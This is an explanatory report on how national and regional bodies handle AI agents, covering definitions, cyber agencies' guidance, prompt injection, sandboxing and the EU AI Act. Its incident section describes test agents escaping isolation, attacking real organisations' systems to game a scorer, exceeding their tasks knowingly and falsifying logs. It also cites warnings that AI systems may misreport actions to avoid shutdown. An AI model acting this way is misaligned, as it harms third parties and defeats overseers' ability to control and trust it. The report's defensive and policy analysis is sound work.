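# Standards and policy work on AI agents by national and regional bodies

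## What counts as an AI agent, and who makes rules for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human intervention. For example, an agent with access to a user's mailbox can send an email, read the reply and act on it, while a chatbot that drafts an email leaves the user to send it. "Agentic AI" is a broader term for systems that combine one or more agents with their tools, memory and data sources.

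Since early 2026, public bodies in Europe, the UK, Asia and Australia have written guidance, standards and tests for AI agents, or have explained how existing laws apply to them. Some of this material is binding law, but much of it is advice, and the two are easy to confuse because the documents look similar.

### How an agent works

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to enter this week's supplier invoices into the payment system. The agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, carries out its requests. The harness sends the model the manager's instruction, a list of available tools ("search mail", "read attachment", "create payment") and perhaps some notes from earlier weeks, which serve as the agent's memory.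 The model returns a request in a fixed format, such as a search for messages since Monday with an invoice attached. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the next step. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message instead of another request. Unlike an ordinary script for the same job, the agent does not follow a sequence of steps written beforehand.

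Permissions determine which of those requests succeed. Under the security rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Here, the agent might be allowed to read one mail folder and draft payments, but not release them. Organisations often grant much more access because narrow permissions take work to set up. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 Australian Signals Directorate publication by six cyber security agencies, gives the everyday examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finance system, email and contracts, where an attacker who compromises one minor tool gains the same access.

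Suppose one invoice contains a line in tiny print telling the reader to change the supplier's bank details. The model receives the manager's instruction and the invoice as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those in a document. If the agent changes the bank details, this is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A chatbot would only give a bad answer, but an agent can misdirect a payment or, in the six agencies' example, download malware because of a phishing email in the mail it monitors. Least privilege does not prevent the injection, but it limits what the attacker gains.

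Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person approve, watch or stop what an agent does. The harness could hold every payment until the manager clicks "approve", keep a log of each step and offer a stop button. But a manager who must approve each mail search saves no time, and one who approves two hundred payments in a row will probably stop reading them. Requiring approval before money leaves the account is easy to justify, but whether to require it for most of the smaller steps is a judgement call.

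### Three official definitions

Two of the six agencies are from the United States, and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They describe agentic AI systems as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The parts they list are the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They count an agent's privileges, meaning what it has permission to access or change, among its attributes. They say such systems differ from earlier uses of language models by working towards "underspecified objectives", acting autonomously and making long-term plans, all "without continuous human intervention". The definition suits security work because an attacker can target every part on the list.

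Study Group 17 handles security for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter sent in June 2026 to the engineers who maintain the internet's protocols, defines an agent as "an autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions", often by calling on tools or other agents, on behalf of users. The six agencies' core description does not include acting on behalf of users, but this element suits a group that works heavily on digital identity and needs to establish whom an agent represents. The group leaves out memory, permissions and human supervision. It also uses "agentic AI" and "AI agent" as synonyms, whereas the six agencies reserve "agentic AI" for the whole system. The group's working definition comes from the terms of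 reference of a new focus group and has not been approved as a standard.

The third definition is American and covers "SI agents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The term follows from an executive order of September 2026. President Trump directed federal bodies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the American definition doesn't require that. Existing legal definitions also remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey in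 *AI by any other name?*.

Despite the label, the definition is fairly conventional. An SI agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them by itself, "in service of a specified goal". It typically consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. Only this definition, of the three, mentions the scaffolding, and it omits the user on whose behalf the agent acts. The invoice task fits both the "specified goal" here and the six agencies' seemingly contradictory "underspecified objectives", because the manager specified the result and left the steps open. CISA and the National Security Agency signed both documents, so their doctrine is unlikely to have changed between May and October.

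A sharper difference is that the US agencies also define a control incident, as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker instructed it. The doctored invoice would therefore not be a control incident in the main US sense, although it is the kind of attack the six agencies have in mind.

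None of the three groups specifies how much autonomy makes a system an agent, so a program that pauses for approval before every action may or may not qualify. This matters little for security advice, which does no harm when applied to a borderline case. A legislature that wanted to impose duties based on whether a system is an agent would have to set the threshold itself.

### The kinds of rule, and their force

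A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and companies that break it face penalties. The EU's AI Act is the main example here. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to ask providers, the companies that develop AI models and put them on the market, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

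Regulators also publish guidance on existing laws. For example, a data protection authority might explain what privacy law requires of a company whose agent reads customers' mail. Such guidance creates no new law, and a court may disagree with it. But companies have a strong reason to follow it, because the regulator that wrote it is usually the one that investigates violations and issues fines.

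Committees of experts write technical standards, most of which are not binding unless a contract or a law refers to them. They still matter in practice because systems need to be compatible. If banks and shops agree on one credential for agents, an agent without it cannot do business with them. Harmonised standards also have legal weight. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is then legally presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets those requirements.

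Companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary frameworks and guidance, such as the six agencies' advice, the American practices and Singapore's framework. These documents can still have some indirect influence when a customer, an insurer or a judge assesses whether a company took reasonable care.

Government tests, by contrast, produce evidence and leave its use to others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to find risks in advanced models before those models reach the public. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 explains that AISI tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

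| Body | Document | Kind of instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Security guidance on agentic AI, May 2026 | Voluntary guidance | None by itself |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | Working definition and list of planned standards, June 2026 | Technical standards in preparation | None yet |
| AISI (UK) | Report on agents' behaviour in its own cyber tests, August 2026 | Government test | Evidence only |
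| NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (US) | Practices for incidents in training and testing, October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | None by itself |
| European Union | AI Act, a general law on AI | Statute | Binding |

### Why the work sped up in 2026

Agents were already in wider use before they made headlines. In April the ITU group set up a new line of work on the security of AI and agents, and by May the six agencies were writing that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The headlines followed between July and September, when several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests.

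The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two accounts of it appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the independent evaluator METR. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models with reduced safeguards could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

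OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got round both restrictions. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board from 8 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents then gained administrator access to a computing cluster in OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

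OpenAI and METR give somewhat different explanations for the attack. OpenAI says a primary cause was agents trying to look up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Both organizations agree that many agents could already produce the correct string but expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion. Some agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

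The record on human oversight is poor. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for any oversight that relies on logs.

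METR's account also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly 7 to 13 July, and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the account, though METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text indicates. The only accounts of the later break-in at OpenAI itself come from the company and advisers it chose. OpenAI calls the whole episode a "warning shot".

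The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test environment, from an outside firm called Irregular, had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, so the models had not broken out of it. The instructions to Claude stated that there was no connection. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend.

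Anthropic withdrew that judgement six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident and also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the internet was real and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The correction matters for policy because the model and the harness often come from different companies. If only the test set-up had been at fault, stricter rules for testers might have been enough. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

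Google followed on 18 September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional target shared a name with a real firm, and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular ran this test too, and confirmed that the same security faults were behind incidents at other labs. The Google and Anthropic cases are therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than two independent cases would be. In AISI's tests, which are a separate source of evidence, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

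The US agencies wrote their October practices for this situation, in which an agent exceeds its limits while a developer is training or testing it. But a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place". Lawyers who spoke to Soares were less sure, because the AI Act focuses on products that a company places on the market, and a model can break into a real company's systems before anyone has offered it for sale.

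## What do the cyber security agencies warn of and recommend?

National cyber security agencies advise governments and companies on protecting their computer systems. Their fullest advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies wrote and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published on 1 May 2026. All six come from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership, so none is an EU agency. The guidance is voluntary and is for anyone who designs, builds, supplies or runs agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure.

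The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security framework. An agent is software running on hardware, so the agencies do not think it needs a security discipline of its own. They add that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents, and that the relevant tools and standards are immature.

### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin with privilege, because an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do. They warn of permissions that are too broad from the start and of stolen identities. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens, which work much like passwords. If several agents share a key, or the key never expires, a thief who copies it can pass for a trusted agent. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may then fail to detect the thief.

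Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation assembles the system. In the agencies' example, a company sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing that component's access. The system sets the agent's permissions at start-up and does not check them again. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent can therefore still use sensitive account functions. It is also poorly separated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

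Behaviour risks include harm that occurs without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that some AI systems behave differently when they are being evaluated, misreport their actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities they have found. The agencies cite no particular cases, but METR's later finding that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of the record makes the warning more credible. ASD's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, a separate alert, gives advice on reducing such risks.

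The agencies' main example of a behaviour risk is a strange choice, because it is also a privilege problem. An employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence and so helping a malicious insider. The deletion succeeded because the agent could write to files across the whole system and nothing checked whether this employee had authority over the logs. Perhaps the model should have treated the request as suspicious, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion however the model behaved.

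Structural risks arise from the connections among agents and tools. The agencies describe a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent that pass work to one another. A small flaw makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. When some parts fail, an agent fills the gap with invented information, which the next agent accepts as true. One of them then picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. No single bug explains the result, so testing each component separately could miss the problem.

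Accountability risks concern the difficulty of tracing an error after it happens. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each has made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. The same prompt can also produce different actions on different occasions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the error. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and hard to search, which limits how much more logging can help.

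### How a minor tool leads to a fraudulent payment

The procurement agent mentioned earlier illustrates several of these risks. An organisation wants the agent to handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers by itself. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Under least privilege, the agent could read contracts but not edit them, and propose payments but not release them, which would make it much less useful to an attacker. The six agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, so that access does not accumulate from one job to the next.

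Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output implicitly. The agencies want agents to authenticate themselves whenever they communicate, but that would not help much here, because the procurement agent's identity is genuine. Their more useful recommendation is to check authorisation afresh for every request, through a central service that applies the organisation's rules. That service would check whether the payment is within the agent's authority, whoever vouches for it.

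An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in an agent's workflow can inherit the agent's privileges. This can happen because tools send text back to the model, which may treat it as an instruction. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, regular checks that each is still secure, and validation of what tools send back. The list would keep out an impostor tool with a similar name, but it would do less against an approved tool that an attacker has since taken over. Validation has to catch that, at least until the next check.

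The attacker now sends the agent carefully worded requests to modify contracts and approve payments. An ordinary user could not do either, but the agent can, and it complies. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Human approval of high-impact actions would interrupt the attack, provided the approver checks the payee. The agencies specify that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could persuade it that no approval was needed. The agencies also recommend cryptographically signing authorised instructions so that the system can reject requests without a valid signature.

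Each fraudulent action appears in the logs under the agent's genuine identity, so the record looks legitimate and the organisation notices late. To counter this, the agencies recommend recording the prompts, the tool calls and the information the agent retrieved, as well as its actions. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and several independent monitoring systems should check one another. An investigator could then trace the payment to a message from the compromised tool, although the money may be gone by then.

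Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these controls because they work even if nobody notices the attack. The later controls need an approver who is paying attention or a monitor that detects a problem in activity that looks normal.

### Practices from design to operation

The six agencies make about a hundred recommendations, grouped by stage of an agent's life cycle but not ranked. Large organisations with a security department can probably cope with this, but a small company has to work out for itself where to start.

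At the design stage, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a registry of trusted agents. The system refuses any agent or key not in the registry. Developers should also build in points where a person can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse the work, and ensure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move to riskier ones by itself. Separate agents should handle separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

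The agencies recommend testing agents during development in simulated environments, where mistakes do no real harm. Testers should vary the agent's tools, its autonomy and the presence of other agents, since each can change its behaviour. They should also carry out red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version that behaved well, and agents should never be able to change their own privileges. Tool descriptions should be neutral in tone, because models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

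The agencies also refer developers to "software bills of materials", inventories of a piece of software's components. Their reading list includes a G7 working group's paper on such inventories for AI, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) hosts on its website.

The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Joint approval by agents seems weaker than the other development practices, because agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, and one injected instruction might cause them all to approve the same harmful action. The agencies also warn elsewhere that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

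Before deployment, organisations should do threat modelling, a structured attempt to work out who might attack a system and how. They should then expand the agent's access in phases and reduce it after failures. An agent that meets an uncertain situation should stop and refer it to a person. During operation, the agencies want continuous monitoring, limits on resource use, and regular tests of whether the agent can bypass its safeguards. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, a check that would also have stopped the malicious insider.

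The plan to expand autonomy as confidence grows depends on good tests, which the agencies do not think exist yet. Current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies write that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation can learn from a trial period that its agent has behaved well so far, but it has little basis for predicting what the agent will do with wider access.

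### Can agents stay confined to low-risk tasks?

The strictest advice in the May guidance is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet the six agencies open the document by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated that observation in July in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), Canada's edition of the guidance. The agencies also explain how to protect high-impact actions, even though an agent limited to low-risk tasks would not take such actions.

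These passages are consistent if low-risk work is only the starting point, and the guidance does end by recommending incremental deployment that starts with such tasks. ASD adopted this reading on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. In a notice about the incident, ASD (2026) told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", and did not repeat the word "only". A company could cite the May document to support either keeping agents to low-risk work permanently or just starting there.

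The agencies' interest in cyber defence is also in tension with limiting agents to low-risk tasks. ASD expects that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". But an agent that repairs servers or disconnects infected machines needs high privileges on sensitive systems, so this work is hardly low-risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more guarded in September. Dave Chismon argues in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can, although they can still do a good deal with it.

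Commentators from the security industry have been broadly supportive. Rajeev Raghunarayan of the security firm Averlon told Information Security Buzz in May that the advice "gets the core issue right", but said network access deserves as much attention as identity and permissions. In August Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, another security firm, said organisations were already putting agents into production while standards and controls remained unsettled (Cunningham, 2026). She was not criticising the low-risk rule, and both firms benefit when customers worry about agents. But if she is right, many organisations have probably already gone beyond low-risk uses.

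The rule is therefore unlikely to hold for whole jobs, but it might hold for single actions. The agencies never define "low-risk", but they ask organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. By that standard, the invoice agent could draft payments freely but would need approval to release them. The classification also has to cover everything the agent can reach, not only its assigned task. OpenAI's agents were assigned a benchmark test, and the harm came from the systems they managed to enter. ASD rightly cautions that OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for that test, so it did not represent normal use.

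### What the NCSC added in May and August

The NCSC, one of the six authors, also published a short summary of the joint guidance in May, which New Business republished. The summary condenses the recommendations into eight steps, beginning with least privilege, and refers readers to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, for baseline requirements. In it, the NCSC also asks organisations to consider whether a process needs AI at all, or whether they could simplify or drop the process.

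The summary's main addition concerns the people responsible for an agent. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Those people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". The joint guidance asks for clear responsibility but does not mention incentives, which are sensible to include. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not grasp their significance. Even an employee who understands a warning may hesitate to halt a valuable system if a false alarm would damage her career.

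Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* highlights another of the summary's rules, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. If "understand" means explaining why the model chose an action, hardly any agent would pass, since the NCSC calls the workings of advanced AI notoriously difficult to interpret. The rule is more workable if "understand" means knowing what the agent did and what it was able to do.

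On 20 August the NCSC published further advice after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. AISI dates the unauthorised actions in its own tests to 25–28 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the August advice is interim and will be replaced by formal guidance. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it is mainly for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy. The NCSC was therefore advising on agents with much greater freedom less than four months after it signed the low-risk rule.

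Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements for human oversight:

- With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen.
- With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene.
- With a human out of the loop, the agent works without review.

A manager who approves each payment is "in the loop", while one who monitors payments and can stop them is "on the loop". For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight, naming the people responsible and enforcing limits by technical means.

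The NCSC also advises that instructions should state what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask, because the agent may interpret its goal literally. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, so on long tasks the harness may compress the earlier part of the conversation, which can lose an important restriction. Turner reports that critical instructions may therefore need repeating. But the NCSC warns organisations not to rely on instructions alone, nor on the safeguards built into a model, because these can be bypassed.

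Most of the protection has to come from a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what an agent can reach. The NCSC grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, which the technology consultant Carl Heaton describes in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026). The first two columns below follow his account, and the third is an inference about how data could still leak if an attacker gained control of the agent.

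| Level | What the agent can reach | Remaining route for a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Any website or server |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | A listed service that accepts data, such as email |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | Whatever the agent sends to the model |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | None, unless the agent escapes |

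On this scale, an agent that can only read is still a risk, contrary to a common assumption. Heaton explains that a hidden instruction in a web page or document can make the agent put private data into the next web address it visits, which requires no write permission. He considers the approved list at level 2 the control that closes this route. That is mostly right, but a list that includes an email service leaves another route open. The higher levels are safer but much less useful. An invoice agent that works with cloud email and an online payment service cannot go beyond level 2.

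The NCSC has a similar scale for computing hardware. At the bottom, the agent runs alongside other work with no isolation, and at the top it has its own machine. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit flaws in their sandboxes, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of each. The Hugging Face incident supports this advice. ASD reports that OpenAI's models got online partly by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally.

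Like the joint guidance, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. It counts every key and logged-in session as part of the agent's "blast radius", the things that a failure could damage. It also suggests having the agent send its requests without a key and having a separate program, or proxy, add the key on the way out. Because the agent never holds the key, an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal it.

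Two further recommendations come from experience of running systems. Organisations could confine early experiments to office hours, when staff can watch, and allow night and weekend work once the controls have proved effective. They should also make an agent's traffic easy for outsiders to identify, for example by using network addresses that anyone can look up. This might have shortened the five days between Hugging Face reporting an intrusion and OpenAI disclosing its role in it.

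The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. Turner notes that the organisation may have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stop the agent's own process. Cutting the connection to the model works because the harness gets each next step from the model. At level 4 of the network scale, though, the model runs inside the sandbox, so the organisation would have to shut the model down there.

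### Australia's advice on harnesses

ASD has paid particular attention to the harness. It updated its guidance on using AI to find flaws in software on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026). Citing benchmark results, ASD (2026) argued that a well-engineered harness can affect an agent's capability as much as the underlying model, and that mid-range models with a good harness can match the best models. Microsoft's harness, for example, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents, which find possible vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that they are real.

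ASD acknowledges that this helps both defenders and attackers who lack access to the most advanced models. It consulted five companies on the update, and four of them (Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI) produce harnesses that ASD lists. Those four have an interest in the claim, though that does not make it wrong.

In September, ASD followed with guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk in agentic systems. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that it urged controls in the harness. The NCSC had earlier reached a similar view of prompt injection and advised concentrating on limiting the damage, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025).

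If the agencies are right, the controls that stop a misled agent have to be outside the model. For example, a model that reads the doctored invoice may well request the change of bank details, but the harness can compare the new details with the supplier's record and hold the payment if they differ. This check is ordinary code, so the invoice's wording can't override it.

The company that runs the agent may not have written that code. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, divides the work among several groups, including model developers, deployers, and suppliers of tools and harnesses. According to the brief, model developers have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection, while deployers can already use sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring. The six agencies tell organisations to define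 legal accountability for agents in their own policies, but a deployer needs a contract or a statute to bind the companies that supplied its model and harness.

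## Does the EU AI Act cover agents?

The EU's AI Act covers agents through broad definitions that the EU adopted in 2024, before agents were in wide use. It is the obvious law for regulating the companies that supply an agent's model and harness, because it assigns duties to each company in the supply chain. However, several of the most relevant duties will not apply until December 2027 or later, and lawyers disagree about whether others cover a model still in testing.

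### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into other products. A typical agent falls under both definitions because its large language model is a general-purpose AI model, and the model and harness together are an AI system.

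The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page for companies, gives the same reading. The Commission acknowledges that the Act does not define "AI agent", but considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". It also calls its thinking "only preliminary". The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, mention agents by name. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

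The Act's requirements for an AI system depend mostly on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, uses subject to transparency rules, and everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people matter most for agents. For example, a sales agent might discover that frightened customers buy more and start frightening them without being told to. Its provider may need to build in safeguards against such behaviour.

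The main rules start at different times, partly because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in June 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | The model's provider | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
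| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | The agent's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The agent's provider and the deployer | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk products, such as surgical robots | The product's provider and the deployer | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

### One agent and three companies

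Suppose a software company builds an office agent on another developer's large model and sells it to a manufacturer, which uses it to enter invoices and write to suppliers. Under the Act, the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the manufacturer is the deployer.

The developer must document certain information about its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). If the model is among the most capable, the Act may also class it as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on one model. According to the Commission's help page, a model's autonomy and use of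 tools can be decisive in this classification. The developer of a model classed this way must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, regardless of who turns the model into an agent.

The software company must make sure the agent tells people it is an AI. The manufacturer has hardly any duties under the Act beyond making sure its staff have some understanding of AI.

That is very little for an agent with access to the company's money. The six cyber security agencies want organisations to classify each action by its impact and whether it can be reversed, but the Act classifies systems mainly by the area in which they work, and bookkeeping is not a high-risk area. The agent would not count as high-risk even if a hidden instruction could make it divert a payment large enough to ruin the manufacturer. Other laws fill some of this gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith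 and colleagues, 2026) lists several that can apply to an agent's provider at the same time, including data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

### When does an agent become high-risk?

The manufacturer's personnel manager now asks the same agent to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so either the software company or the manufacturer will have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. Which one depends largely on how the software company described its product.

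The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Many office agents are sold as able to do almost anything, so this reading would make a lot of them high-risk.

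In *Regulating AI Agents*, the most detailed legal analysis of the subject, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". Lawyers had not known whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing its agent's purpose narrowly. The article extends *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report that Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet wrote for The Future Society, a non-profit. Gardhouse works there too, so the two publications are better read as one developing argument than as independent findings.

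But if the software company clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials, the provider's duties could fall on the manufacturer, because a deployer takes on those duties when it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The manufacturer would then have to show that an agent it did not build, running on a model it has never examined, meets the Act's requirements. It is unclear whether a single instruction from a manager is enough to change the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

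The Digital Omnibus gives a company in this position some help. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and allow access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A provider that does so can avoid both the high-risk requirements and the duty to cooperate, leaving its customer with most of the responsibility but less information than the provider has. This exception makes sense when the customer has ignored a plain warning, but it works less well for agents because a customer may need only a sentence to put one to a new use.

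Under the draft, the agent would remain high-risk even if a person checked its rankings, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that if several agents feed information to a system that makes the decision, the Commission would classify the whole arrangement as one system. A company therefore could not split a recruitment system into small agents and claim that none of them is high-risk.

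### Do the high-risk requirements suit agents?

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks continuously and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Testers can measure the accuracy of a system that recognises objects in photographs by counting its right answers, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many agents' tasks have no single right answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Ranking job applicants is similar, since two good recruiters may rank the same applicants differently.

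They consider robustness, or resilience to errors and unexpected conditions, a better fit for agents, although still hard to achieve. An agent can also do well at one task and badly at the next, which an average score would hide. They describe an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude model ran a small office shop. It found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person.

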